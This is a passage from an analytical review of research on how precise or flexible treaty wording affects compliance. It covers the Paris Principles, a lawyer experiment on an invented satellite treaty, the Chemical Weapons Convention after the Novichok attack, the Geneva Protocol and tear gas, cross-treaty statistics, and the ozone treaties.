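The study's "flexible" category combines vague wording with options and caveats, so the study can't show which of them matters. According to Linos and Pegram, the Principles mostly introduce firm recommendations with "shall" and flexible ones with "may". The study therefore largely compares required features with optional ones, and it shows less about duties that use "shall" but are vague, such as "shall adequately test". The Principles do contain one such duty, to give institutions "adequate funding". Linos and Pegram (2015), in *Interrogating Form and Function*, note that the text offers little guidance on what this means, and they don't include funding among their 22 design features.

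Some of the classifications are also debatable. The Principles, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1994), require "as broad a mandate as possible", which is classed as firm although few people could say how broad that is. The clause on civil society, also classed as firm, lets a state choose between including representatives and giving the institution powers to cooperate with them. A second scholar put 21 of the 22 features in the same categories, so the coding is consistent, but both readers could have been too quick to class clauses as firm because they contain the word "shall". Random errors of this sort would tend to shrink the measured gap between firm and flexible wording, so they cast less doubt on the finding than on the labels.

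### Beyond the Paris Principles

The Principles aren't legally binding, and the resolution that endorsed them recognises each state's right to choose the framework that suits it. Linos and Pegram consider this a hard test of whether wording matters, and they expect firm wording to matter at least as much in binding treaties. That is plausible for states that join, but the study couldn't observe governments refusing to sign because the wording was firm, since the General Assembly addressed the Principles to every state.

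Linos and Pegram looked at a dozen countries that might have been expected to have an active institution but didn't. In most of them, civil war, brutal dictatorship or isolation would probably have prevented one under any wording. But they found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have acted sooner if the firm recommendations had been more flexible. They also concede that their result for flexible wording may not carry over to treaties that governments negotiate themselves, since governments may feel more committed to a text they helped to write.

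The study measures what governments wrote into an institution's charter, and a good charter doesn't guarantee that people are treated better. Founding an institution is also a single, visible act, unlike a duty that a government must perform every year. A 2013 study by Cole and Ramirez, which Linos and Pegram discuss, found that the institutions' effectiveness depended on the kind of rights at stake and not on specific design features. Linos and Pegram found that experts rated institutions with more of the 22 safeguards as more effective, including in authoritarian states, but this is only a correlation. In a follow-up, *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), they concluded that formal safeguards contribute greatly to effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments. The power to hear complaints, which the drafters in Paris had made optional, was particularly useful because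 it helped institutions build broad public support.

Nobody seems to have published a formal replication of the 2016 study. *More on International Principles for Anticorruption Agencies*, a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, called the substitution theory plausible but was less sure that Linos and Pegram had solved the selection problem. The post compared the Paris Principles with the 2012 Jakarta Statement, a set of principles for anti-corruption agencies whose supporters had taken the Paris text as a model. The blogger thought many of the Jakarta principles were too open-ended to commit governments to anything in particular.

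## Randomised experiments with lawyers and the public

Researchers who assign wording at random avoid the selection problem, because no government has chosen which duties to write precisely. But they can do this only with invented treaties and survey questions, so they measure how people read a rule or feel about breaking it, not what states do.

In the experiment closest to treaty practice, Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, asked 450 people with legal training whether an invented treaty restricted a new kind of satellite. The theory behind the experiment is that vague and general wording have opposite effects when technology changes after a rule is written. Canfil calls vagueness divergent flexibility, because lawyers can defend opposite readings equally well, and generality convergent flexibility, because it pushes readers towards the same answer. For example, a park that banned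 "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885 would have needed a new rule a year later, when the first motor car appeared, but a ban on "vehicles" would have covered cars too.

The theory also relies on the Lotus principle, which comes from a 1927 decision of the Permanent Court of International Justice. Under this principle, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, so a list of prohibited items permits everything not on it. Canfil predicted that lawyers would apply specific wording most readily to familiar technology and least readily to novel technology, and that broader wording would fall in between for both.

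### An invented treaty on satellites

Participants read that the year was 2039 and that every country had ratified an Orbital Convention ten years earlier. The convention let each country deploy up to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, while "permitted" ones did not count towards the limit. One country had invented a satellite called XNS. If XNS was restricted, deploying it would take that country over its limit and breach the treaty. The convention had no procedure for settling disputes and no provision for withdrawal.

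Canfil varied three things at random, which made eight versions of the case:

- The technology. In the familiar version, XNS followed a repeating path around the Earth. In the novel version its path never exactly repeated, and it circled the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
- The wording. The specific text described restricted satellites partly by their orbit around a "planetary barycenter", a centre of mass tied to a planet. The broader text had "gravitational centerpoint", with no mention of planets.
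- The client. Some participants advised a neutral registration office that wanted an unbiased assessment. The others advised the government that had invented XNS and regarded it as a top national priority.

Canfil recruited participants through national security law societies at five American law schools, using a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They were a mix of advanced students and practitioners, and a third were not American. Canfil asked for thirty minutes' work, but the median participant spent more than two hours and wrote about 600 words. This effort matters because a careless reader could easily miss that a satellite circling three bodies might not be orbiting a planet.

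Each participant said whether XNS was restricted or permitted, or answered "don't know", and then rated their confidence. Canfil multiplied the two answers to get a seven-point scale, in effect from −3 (certainly permitted) to +3 (certainly restricted). The −4.837 in the table is interpreted as the interaction term in Canfil's regression, which is the extra effect of specific wording when the satellite is novel.

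| What changed | Effect on the score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific instead of broader wording, familiar satellite | +1.659 | Yes |
| Extra effect of specific wording when the satellite is novel | −4.837 | Yes |
| Government client instead of neutral office | −0.272 | No |

On this reading, specific wording made lawyers more confident that the treaty restricted the familiar satellite, but lowered the score for the novel one by about 3.2 points (1.659 minus 4.837), more than half the length of the scale. With the broader text, participants tended to conclude that the treaty restricted both satellites.

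In their essays, participants given the specific text and the novel satellite typically argued that the treaty permitted XNS and that only a formal amendment could change this. Those given the broader text reasoned by analogy and argued that restricting XNS was fair and matched what the drafters had wanted.

Participants reached much the same conclusions whether they advised the ambitious government or the neutral office, but they gave different reasons. The office's advisers relied on the plain meaning of the text, while the government's advisers wrote more about credibility and legitimacy and warned that other countries would treat a convenient reading as a breach.

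### How far the experiment reaches

Two of the four key clauses in Canfil's "imprecise" treaty were general and two were vague. Canfil mixed them deliberately, reasoning that if lawyers still converged on a restrictive reading when the vague clauses encouraged different readings, generality must have the stronger effect. That is a fair inference about the mixture, but no participant saw a treaty that was only vague. The experiment therefore cannot show how lawyers would read a duty to "adequately test" AI models, though Canfil's theory predicts that they would disagree.

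An average can also hide disagreement among readers. Readings of the broader text were slightly less restrictive than the theory's simplest form would suggest, and Canfil concedes that vague clauses may have caused some disagreement or doubt. The main safeguard against this is the client comparison, since lawyers with a motive to exploit vague clauses should have moved towards "permitted", and they barely did. But the client effect was not significant at the 10 per cent level, so its 95 per cent confidence interval must reach to at least −0.6, or a tenth of the scale. The data are therefore consistent with a modest client effect, but not with one close to the size of the wording effect.

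The pressure from the client was also mild, because an imaginary government cannot fire its lawyer or ask a more obliging one. Canfil argues that participants had a financial incentive to please the client. But judges, one of them a senior law professor, awarded the prizes for clarity, issue-spotting, logic and persuasiveness, so a participant could reasonably have guessed that a strained argument would lose.

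This may be why the result looks so different from what happened in Chile, where a minister used the optional wording of the Paris Principles to justify a weaker human rights institution. The wording also differed. "May" explicitly gives a government permission, whereas Canfil's clauses all defined the scope of a limit.

### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil adds two historical cases to show that the same effect operates outside the experiment. One is about the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex with three lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients. The lists did not include novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. In March 2018 someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. According to Canfil, the convention bans substances by listing their exact chemical structures, so other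 states "could not allege a violation" and had to amend the lists instead.

The convention's text contradicts this. Under Article II, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. Inspectors use the lists to determine what to check, and according to the *Annex on Chemicals* published by the OPCW, the agency that implements the convention, the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, listed or not. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* adds that the criterion was meant to cover chemicals not yet developed.

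Governments did quickly allege a violation. According to Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council on 13 March 2018 that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated in chemical weapons use. Two days later, in a joint statement, the UK government's *Salisbury attack* (2018), the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States called any such use by a member state "a clear violation" of the convention. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats.

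Canfil also writes that everyone agreed Russia was responsible, but Russia rejected the accusation outright and told Britain to use the convention's formal procedure for clarifying disputes. According to Kelle, Britain raised the matter at the OPCW without invoking that procedure. The main obstacle to an agreed finding against Russia was therefore the dispute over who was responsible, which a longer list would not have settled.

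Although the convention already prohibited novichoks as weapons, governments spent a long time on the amendment because listing the agents brought declarations and inspections, as Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC*. Governments now have to declare most facilities that make or hold the listed agents, describe planned work each year and admit inspectors. A general ban on harmful purposes is much harder to apply to a laboratory that has a small quantity and says it is studying antidotes than to an attack, which reveals its purpose.

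The lists were slow to change:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | The attack in Salisbury |
| October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of novichoks |
| November 2018 | Russia makes a rival proposal in five parts |
| January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the three countries' proposal by consensus |
| February 2019 | The council does not recommend Russia's proposal, mainly because members disagree about the fifth part |
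| April 2019 | Russia objects to the three countries' proposal, which sends both to the full conference |
| September 2019 | Russia drops the fifth part |
| November 2019 | The conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

The case still supports Canfil's theory, though not in the way Canfil describes. The convention's general rule covered the new weapon from the first day, while its specific lists did not cover it until 27 months later. Comparing these two parts of one treaty is better than comparing two treaties from different eras, as Canfil does, because the member states, the weapon and the politics were the same for both parts.

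Drafters can also make a list more general. The three countries proposed whole families of chemicals. Canfil cites an estimate that these families covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, many of them not very toxic. Russia's narrower version of the same families covered seven. The conference adopted the wide version. It also accepted a single novichok from Russia's list but left out the related chemicals. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz criticised this omission as a loophole. They also warned that another novichok family was still missing. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that, according to Canfil, was again not on the lists.

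Lack of foresight doesn't fully explain the original gap either. Canfil writes that the other negotiators left novichoks out by accident. But Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew about novichoks by the 1990s and kept them out of the talks because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and telling other countries how to make a new class of weapon. A general ban avoids that problem, since negotiators don't have to name what they are worried about.

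### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

Canfil's other case is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a treaty of fewer than 350 words against the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and anything analogous. In March 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas in combat, including types far stronger than those used when the protocol was written. Many governments objected, including close American allies. Canfil argues that the protocol's general wording led most states to treat tear gas as covered. The United States, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, then gave up using tear gas in war and accepted the restrictive reading.

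Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. Canfil quotes an American government review from August 1969, which found that "probably the balance of opinion favors" the restrictive reading. Only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American position, and several of Nixon's own lawyers privately thought tear gas was illegal under the protocol. The lawyers in the satellite experiment reacted in much the same way.

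The official record does not support the second half. In 1966 the United States told critics at the United Nations that the protocol did not apply to nontoxic gases, according to a history from NTI, a security organisation. The US State Department (1970) prepared a submission telling the Senate that the United States did not consider the protocol to ban riot control agents, the official term for tear gas and similar chemicals. In August 1970, according to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Nixon asked the Senate to approve the protocol on the understanding that it allowed the first use of tear gas. Canfil instead says that Nixon resigned before he could resubmit it.

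The Senate's foreign relations committee supported the protocol but rejected the administration's reading of it. In the *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, US State Department officials forecast that the protocol would fall short of the necessary two thirds of the Senate under that reading, and that it would probably also fail under the restrictive reading if the administration opposed it.

President Ford's administration got round this by changing the policy but not the legal position. Iklé, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, told senators that the president was "reaffirming the current U.S. understanding" of the protocol's scope but would renounce the first use of riot control agents in war "as a matter of national policy". Ratification followed in January 1975, and Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, formalised the renunciation that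 April. The order kept exceptions for defensive uses that save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war or responding to attackers who hide behind civilians.

The protocol's wording influenced American conduct but did not lead the government to accept the majority's interpretation. Lawyers inside the administration mostly read the text as Canfil's theory predicts, but for years their government publicly defended a different reading. The satellite experiment leaves out this step from advice to policy. The Senate also strongly influenced the outcome, and a government without such a legislature might have held out longer.

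The protocol is also an imperfect example of general wording. "Other gases" could mean all other gases or only other poisonous ones, and the American argument depended on that uncertainty. Vague and general wording are easy to tell apart in a park rule, but negotiators and lawyers may disagree about whether a treaty's wording is vague or general.

The Chemical Weapons Convention later expressly prohibited riot control agents as a method of warfare, but Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020) disputes that the ban fully holds for the United States, citing the four exceptions in Ford's order.

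### Public opinion and laboratory games

Some theories of compliance depend on voters, who may punish a government for breaking its word. In a survey experiment, *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013), Geoffrey Wallace asked Americans about torture in interrogations and varied the obligation (how binding the rules were), precision and delegation in descriptions of international agreements against it. Greater precision and delegation of enforcement to a third party moved opinion against torture more than greater obligation did, which made little difference.

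This suggests that a precise text with an outside monitor might win more public support for compliance than a vague one with full legal force. That would matter for AI, where governments often argue about whether a commitment should be binding before they have settled what it requires. But the result may not carry over to AI, because many people already have strong moral views about torture, while few voters have any view on how a developer should test a model. Survey respondents were also shown the rule, whereas most people never learn how precisely a treaty is worded.

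Laboratory games offer less direct evidence, on how people respond to uncertain targets. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of players contribute money to avoid a loss they would all suffer if their total fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold, groups usually managed to cooperate. When they knew only the range it fell in, cooperation collapsed, because no player could tell whether one more contribution would save the group or be wasted. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did far less harm to cooperation.

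A vague treaty target could have a similar effect, since members who don't know how much is enough have no obvious point to coordinate on. But the players in the game were uncertain about nature and did not have to interpret a text. Negotiators can replace "adequate" with a number whenever they agree on one, but doing so does not reveal where the danger point is. If the number is wrong, countries could comply perfectly and still suffer the loss.

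## Statistical comparisons across treaties and rules

Statistical comparisons use records of real conduct, so they can show what governments do when obeying a rule is against their interests, which surveys and invented treaties can't. But they bring back the selection problem. Realist scholars, who explain world politics mainly through power, take this problem furthest. Bernauer's *The effect of international environmental institutions* summarises their view that power and national interests determine both how states design an institution and what happens afterwards, and that any correlation between the two is therefore spurious. On this view, a precise treaty with a good compliance record would show only that powerful states had wanted the result anyway.

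Researchers can try to adjust statistically for states' power and interests, or compare rules that bind the same states at the same time. Comparing rules within one treaty is more convincing, but it is possible for few treaties. Both methods need a measure of how precise a text is.

### Measuring precision

Length is the crudest measure of a treaty's precision. It assumes that detail takes up space, but the 1963 nuclear test ban is short and clearly prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. In the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, the number of sentences had almost no relation to how vague the sentences were.

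Researchers can also read each treaty and score it by hand. Koremenos and Hong's *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* uses a four-step scale from very vague to very precise. Human readers notice context, but they disagree with one another. Abbott and colleagues described the European Union's rules as highly precise, while other scholars have called the EU an organisation of "studied imprecision".

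Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, measured an environmental treaty's precision by whether it sets a quantified target. They had tried finer scales, but most of their treaties didn't fit the categories and the scores became less reliable. A yes-or-no measure is easier to repeat, but it can classify a flat ban without numbers as imprecise. It can also produce odd results, such as putting the UN desertification convention, whose provisions mainly concern planning, reporting and cooperation, in the same class as the Kyoto Protocol, which sets national emission limits.

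A newer method uses a computer to search for vague words. Its dictionary contains 54 of them, including "appropriate", "reasonable", "necessary" and "adequate", and any sentence with at least one counts as imprecise. By this measure, an average of 9.3 per cent of the sentences in the 76 founding treaties were imprecise. The declaration that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) scored zero, and the Helsinki Final Act scored highest, at 23.4 per cent.

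Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer, which is an advantage. But the dictionary doesn't include "may", so a clause such as "Each party may test AI models before release" would count as perfectly precise. The index would therefore miss most of the contrast that Linos and Pegram found mattered in the Paris Principles. It also leaves out "good faith", the phrase that makes the nuclear disarmament duty so hard to assess. A text that requires very little can also score well, which is probably part of the reason ASEAN's short declaration did. The count also covered only the main body of each treaty, which is a problem for framework treaties. Where negotiators put a vague duty in the main text and the detail in an annex or protocol, the index would record only the vague duty.

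### Where negotiators choose precise wording

Koremenos and Hong scored a random sample of 234 international agreements.

| Subject | Very vague | Somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (103) | 0% | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Environment (43) | 2% | 28% | 49% | 21% |
| Human rights (41) | 7% | 32% | 46% | 15% |
| Security (47) | 2% | 17% | 45% | 36% |

Most agreements are fairly precise, and those on human rights are the vaguest. One explanation is that governments never meant to keep their human rights promises. Koremenos and Hong offer another, based on two kinds of problem. In a distribution problem, several agreements are possible and states strongly prefer different ones. In a coordination problem, states must settle on exactly the same conduct or some will be worse off than with no agreement.

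A ban on child labour involves a distribution problem but hardly any coordination problem. Governments may argue over whether childhood ends at 15 or 18, but a country that protects everyone under 18 still gains if its neighbour protects only those under 15, so the treaty can leave "child" undefined. A treaty that only required two rival powers to "reduce ballistic weapons" would be dangerous, because the side that cut more could end up weaker than if it had never signed. Koremenos and Hong found distribution problems behind 56 per cent of the human rights agreements and coordination problems behind only 5 per cent. For security agreements, the figures were 26 and 45 per cent.

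This complicates the usual account of selection. If the explanation is right, states write precisely where a mismatch would hurt them, and the resulting duties can be hard or easy to meet. A raw comparison could therefore make precise treaties look better or worse than they are, and researchers can't tell which without knowing what problem each treaty was meant to solve.

Courts also complicate the comparison. Koremenos and Hong cite earlier work by Koremenos, which found that less precise agreements were more likely to give an international body authority over disputes. The word count also shows that founding treaties tend to be vaguer where states delegate more authority. If vague treaties with a court and precise treaties without one had the same compliance record, a researcher who ignored the courts would conclude that wording makes no difference, when the courts might have been making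 up for the vague wording.

### Clear and disputed violations in war

Studies of the laws of war come closer to testing whether clarity affects conduct. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's treatment of one enemy on one issue, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and a team of assistants scored how serious and frequent the violations were, and whether they clearly broke the law or were open to legal dispute.

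In 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance, and 6 per cent virtually none. The two sides' records were usually similar, which suggests that armies restrain themselves partly because they fear retaliation. This reciprocity was 28 to 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than in other cases.

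If vague wording weakens retaliation by leaving room for excuses, states should respond more strongly to clear breaches than to disputed ones. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) tested this prediction, and Koremenos and Hong quote the result. Clear breaches drew stronger responses when at least one side had not ratified the treaty, a difference significant at the 0.1 per cent level. When both sides had ratified, clarity had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

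One reading is that joint ratification gives both sides a shared standard, so they no longer depend on each breach being obvious. But the evidence is thin. The later book draft contains only ten cases of clearly disputed violations between states that had both ratified, and both sides complied well in all ten. Only a very large effect would show up in so small a sample. The draft also interprets its result in two ways. One passage calls the effect of clarity surprisingly small, while a later one says that states respond more strongly to clear violations and counts this in favour of "bright lines". Only the result without joint ratification supports the later passage.

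Morrow handles some selection problems well. The analysis adjusts for the issue, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war, and it uses a standard technique to account for each side's influence on the other's conduct. It can't adjust for a government's choice of how to break a rule. A government that wants to avoid retaliation may choose a violation that it can defend and that is perhaps minor. Disputed breaches would then coincide with mild responses even if the treaty's wording had no effect on the response.

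The issue at stake mattered more than clarity. From best to worst average compliance, the order was:

1. chemical and biological weapons
2. armistices and ceasefires
3. conduct at sea
4. aerial bombing
5. cultural property
6. treatment of the wounded
7. prisoners of war
8. treatment of civilians

Compliance was about one full level lower at the bottom of this list than at the top, for example low instead of high. Morrow attributes the order to individual soldiers' opportunities to commit violations. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can shoot a civilian or a prisoner. An enemy then has trouble telling a policy of atrocity from poor discipline, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply.

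Differences in precision do not explain this ranking. The Geneva Protocol's ban on "other gases" was short and open to argument, yet states complied best on chemical weapons. Aerial bombing ranks fourth, although no treaty on it ever entered into force and Morrow had to judge conduct against draft rules instead. However, chemical weapons rank first partly because of how Morrow scored compliance. Morrow assumed that any state could have acquired chemical weapons and counted a state as compliant if the specialist histories mentioned no use, so even a state that never considered gas has a perfect record.

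Clarity appears more important in close historical study. Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* examines prisoners of war in both world wars. It lists uncertainty about what restraint meant among the main difficulties, along with unwilling governments and practical problems on the battlefield. Broad scores for a whole war could easily hide such misunderstandings.

### Rules an inspector can check

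The best comparison for separating precision from ease of monitoring is between two sets of rules for oil tankers in the same treaty system. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) reports that tanker operators broke the discharge limits but almost always installed the required equipment.

The discharge limits were specific (Mitchell 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*). Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge could leave no visible trace of oil on the water. Farther out, a tanker could release no more than 60 litres per mile. Its total discharge over a voyage in ballast (without cargo) could not exceed 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. A tanker that carried 100,000 tons might have 400 tons of oil left clinging to its tanks, but could legally discharge less than 7 tons.

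Both limits were hard to enforce. To prove a breach of the 60-litre limit, a patrol had to find the tanker at sea and establish its rate of discharge, and then only the state where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors at oil-exporting ports could detect a breach of the total limit more easily, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil at sea. But an exporting state had little to gain from punishing a customer for polluting another country's coast.

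The equipment rules required separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil, or both, depending on the ship's age. An inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had them, and so could the officials who approved it during construction. Mitchell attributes the rules' success to this visibility, credible penalties such as detention, the use of governments' existing inspection systems, and the fact that the rules prevented violations. An owner whose ship has separate ballast tanks no longer has to decide on every voyage whether to dump oily ballast.

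This comparison deals with selection unusually well. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so national wealth or respect for law can't explain the gap. If states simply obeyed whichever rules were cheaper, they should have complied more with the discharge limits. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling under the discharge limits could save some $17,000 per voyage in recovered oil. Most shipping states also objected to the equipment rules, and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for even more expensive double hulls.

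The $17,000 saving is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's statement that both sets of rules gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. The saving probably often went to the oil companies that owned the cargo, rather than to the tanker owners. Oil companies favoured the total limit because it forced independent tanker owners to stop dumping the companies' oil at sea.

Both rules in Mitchell's study were precise, so it shows that precision is not enough, but it can't show how a vague equipment rule would have worked. Such a rule would probably have worked badly. An official can detain a ship that lacks separate ballast tanks, but would hesitate to detain one for lacking "suitable equipment", since the owner could dispute the meaning of "suitable" in court. Precise wording seems to help mainly when it describes something outsiders can easily observe. The amount of oil a ship leaves in the sea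 is a precise quantity, but few outsiders can measure it.

Ceasefires between states provide some support for this. Peace tends to last longer under stronger agreements, even after adjusting for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and how the two sides compared in strength. These adjustments matter because enemies might sign strong agreements only when they are already unlikely to fight again. The provisions that help include demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. The effects of wording and monitoring are hard to separate here. A demilitarised zone needs an exact line on a map, but the line is useful because each side can see when the other's troops cross it.

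### Discretion in European Union law

The European Union is useful for studying compliance because its members can't normally avoid a rule by declining to ratify it. A directive sets a result that all members must achieve, and each government has to write it into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition. Some directives leave governments more discretion than others.

In *The Paradox of Compliance* (2007), Robert Thomson, René Torenvlied and Javier Arregui found that governments were more likely to infringe a directive when they disagreed with its content and it gave them little discretion. But discretion also tended to lengthen delays in transposing directives into national law. The first finding favours flexible wording and the second favours firm wording, so the conclusion depends on whether a researcher counts infringements or delays.

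By including how far each government disagreed with a directive, the study addresses one of the main sources of selection, since a government's dislike of a rule affects both how hard it bargains for discretion and how well it complies later. The infringement result is still ambiguous, because conduct that would breach a tight directive may be lawful under one that allows more discretion. Fewer infringements could therefore mean better conduct or only a lower standard. The delays are easier to interpret, because a deadline is equally clear however vague the rest of the directive is. Perhaps governments with more options simply take longer to choose among them, in which case the delay is a result of flexibility and not a sign of evasion.

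Discretion is not quite the same as vagueness either, since a directive can offer a menu of exactly defined methods.

### The price of precision in members

Outside the European Union, a government that dislikes a precise rule can decline to join the treaty. Bernauer and colleagues counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They adjusted for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open to members.

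| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Help for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

If all members had equal weight, a treaty with 30 per cent fewer members would need each remaining member to do about 43 per cent more to achieve the same total. Precision could well produce that much extra effort in some treaties, but the study measured only membership, so its results don't show when this happens. Similarly, states are less likely to ratify human rights treaties with more demanding obligations, on a measure that combines how precise and how strong the wording is.

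Monitoring and enforcement provisions, however, did not seem to deter states. Bernauer and colleagues find this encouraging, though they admit that many provisions may have been too weak to worry any government.

The figure for help to developing countries can't be a literal effect, because it can imply more members than there are states. For a treaty that would have attracted 40 members, the model predicts 28 if a quantified target is added, and 209 if help for developing countries is added too. More likely, negotiators include such help in treaties they already intend the whole world to join, a possibility Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge.

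The model predicts 118 ratifications for the 1992 climate convention, which was coded as having no quantified targets, and only 64 for the Kyoto Protocol, which had them. Most of this gap comes from how long each treaty had been open. By 2006, states had been able to sign the convention for about fourteen years and the protocol for only about eight. The model's coefficients imply about 112 ratifications for Kyoto if it had been open as long as the convention, because other differences in design nearly cancel the effect of its targets.

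Selection probably makes targets look like less of a deterrent to joining than they are. Negotiators who expect a target to drive countries away can weaken or drop it before the treaty opens for ratification, and treaties that fail during negotiations never enter the data. Bernauer and colleagues concede both points, but reply that if negotiators always adjusted treaties to suit everyone, all treaties would attract about the same number of members, and membership actually ranges from 1 to 180. This rules out only the most extreme version of the objection. Some environmental problems concern far more countries than others, which would produce a wide range even if design had no effect. The main results also held when Bernauer and colleagues looked separately at rich and poor, large and small, and democratic and autocratic countries, which is more reassuring.

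### Enforcement across many treaties

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022), which gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 with stronger methods. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators control that showed potential to improve results.

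A synthesis of this kind can exclude weak studies, but its results are still subject to the selection problems of the studies it keeps. States may agree to enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, as Downs and colleagues would warn, and trade treaties may do well because each member gains directly from access to the others' markets. The synthesis also leaves open whether precise wording helps, since enforcement and precision often come together because a body that can impose penalties needs a standard to apply, as the port inspectors did with tankers.

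Negotiators may still face a trade-off between enforcement and membership, even though the synthesis suggests that enforcement can improve results and the membership figures show no apparent loss of ratifications. If environmental treaties attracted members despite their enforcement clauses because the clauses had no force, then clauses strong enough to change conduct could still drive governments away. The tanker case suggests one way to avoid this, since ports enforced the equipment rules against individual ships and no government had to punish another.

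## The ozone treaties, from the Vienna Convention to the Kigali Amendment

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, then common in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, would drift upwards and destroy part of the layer. Governments agreed on a vague convention in 1985 and on exact limits two and a half years later. Supporters of framework treaties often cite this sequence. The limits have worked well, but it is much less clear that the convention deserves the credit.

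### A convention without controls

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) opened negotiations in 1982, and two camps soon formed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most aerosol sprays, and several of them had already restricted aerosols at home. The European Community wanted to cap the capacity of CFC factories. It already had such a cap, and its factories had enough spare capacity to keep raising output under it. Each camp was proposing a precise rule that it already met, much as the selection problem would predict, and neither would accept the other's.

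In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna gave up on a protocol and adopted the Vienna Convention alone. *Article 2* of the convention, as published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, requires members to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment from damage to the ozone layer. They must also cooperate on research and adopt laws "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". The convention set no percentages or dates for reducing any chemical.

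The conference also passed a non-binding resolution on CFCs. In it, governments asked UNEP to hold a workshop on the economics of controls, restart the protocol talks and call a diplomatic conference, if possible in 1987. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

| | Vienna Convention (1985) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | "Appropriate measures" | For five named CFCs, no more than the 1986 level from July 1989, 20% less from July 1993 and 50% less from July 1998 |
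| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | "Appropriate measures" | For three named halons, no more than the 1986 level from 1992 |
| Allowance for poorer states | "The means at their disposal and their capabilities" | Ten extra years for developing countries that use less than 0.3 kg per person a year |

The protocol kept the convention's allowance for poorer states but expressed it as a number that anyone could check. Its preamble, reprinted in the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, also refers to the members' vague obligation under the convention "to take appropriate measures".

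The vague duty in the Vienna Convention had no visible effect of its own. Chemical companies made more of the two main CFCs in 1987 than in 1985. No government was in breach, because the convention was not yet in force, but a breach would have been hard to prove even if it had been.

### What made the later rules firm

The protocol limits a calculated total for each group of chemicals. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, and exported 20 tonnes of the CFC-11. Its consumption was 100 + 40 − 20 = 120, so a 50 per cent cut would bring it to 60. The country could reach that figure by giving up CFC-113 and making 20 tonnes less CFC-11.

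This leaves governments free to choose the cheapest cuts, while officials can still check the total against factory and customs records. Measuring the gas that leaks from millions of refrigerators would have been far harder. As with the oil tanker rules that Mitchell studied, negotiators wrote a precise rule about something outsiders could observe.

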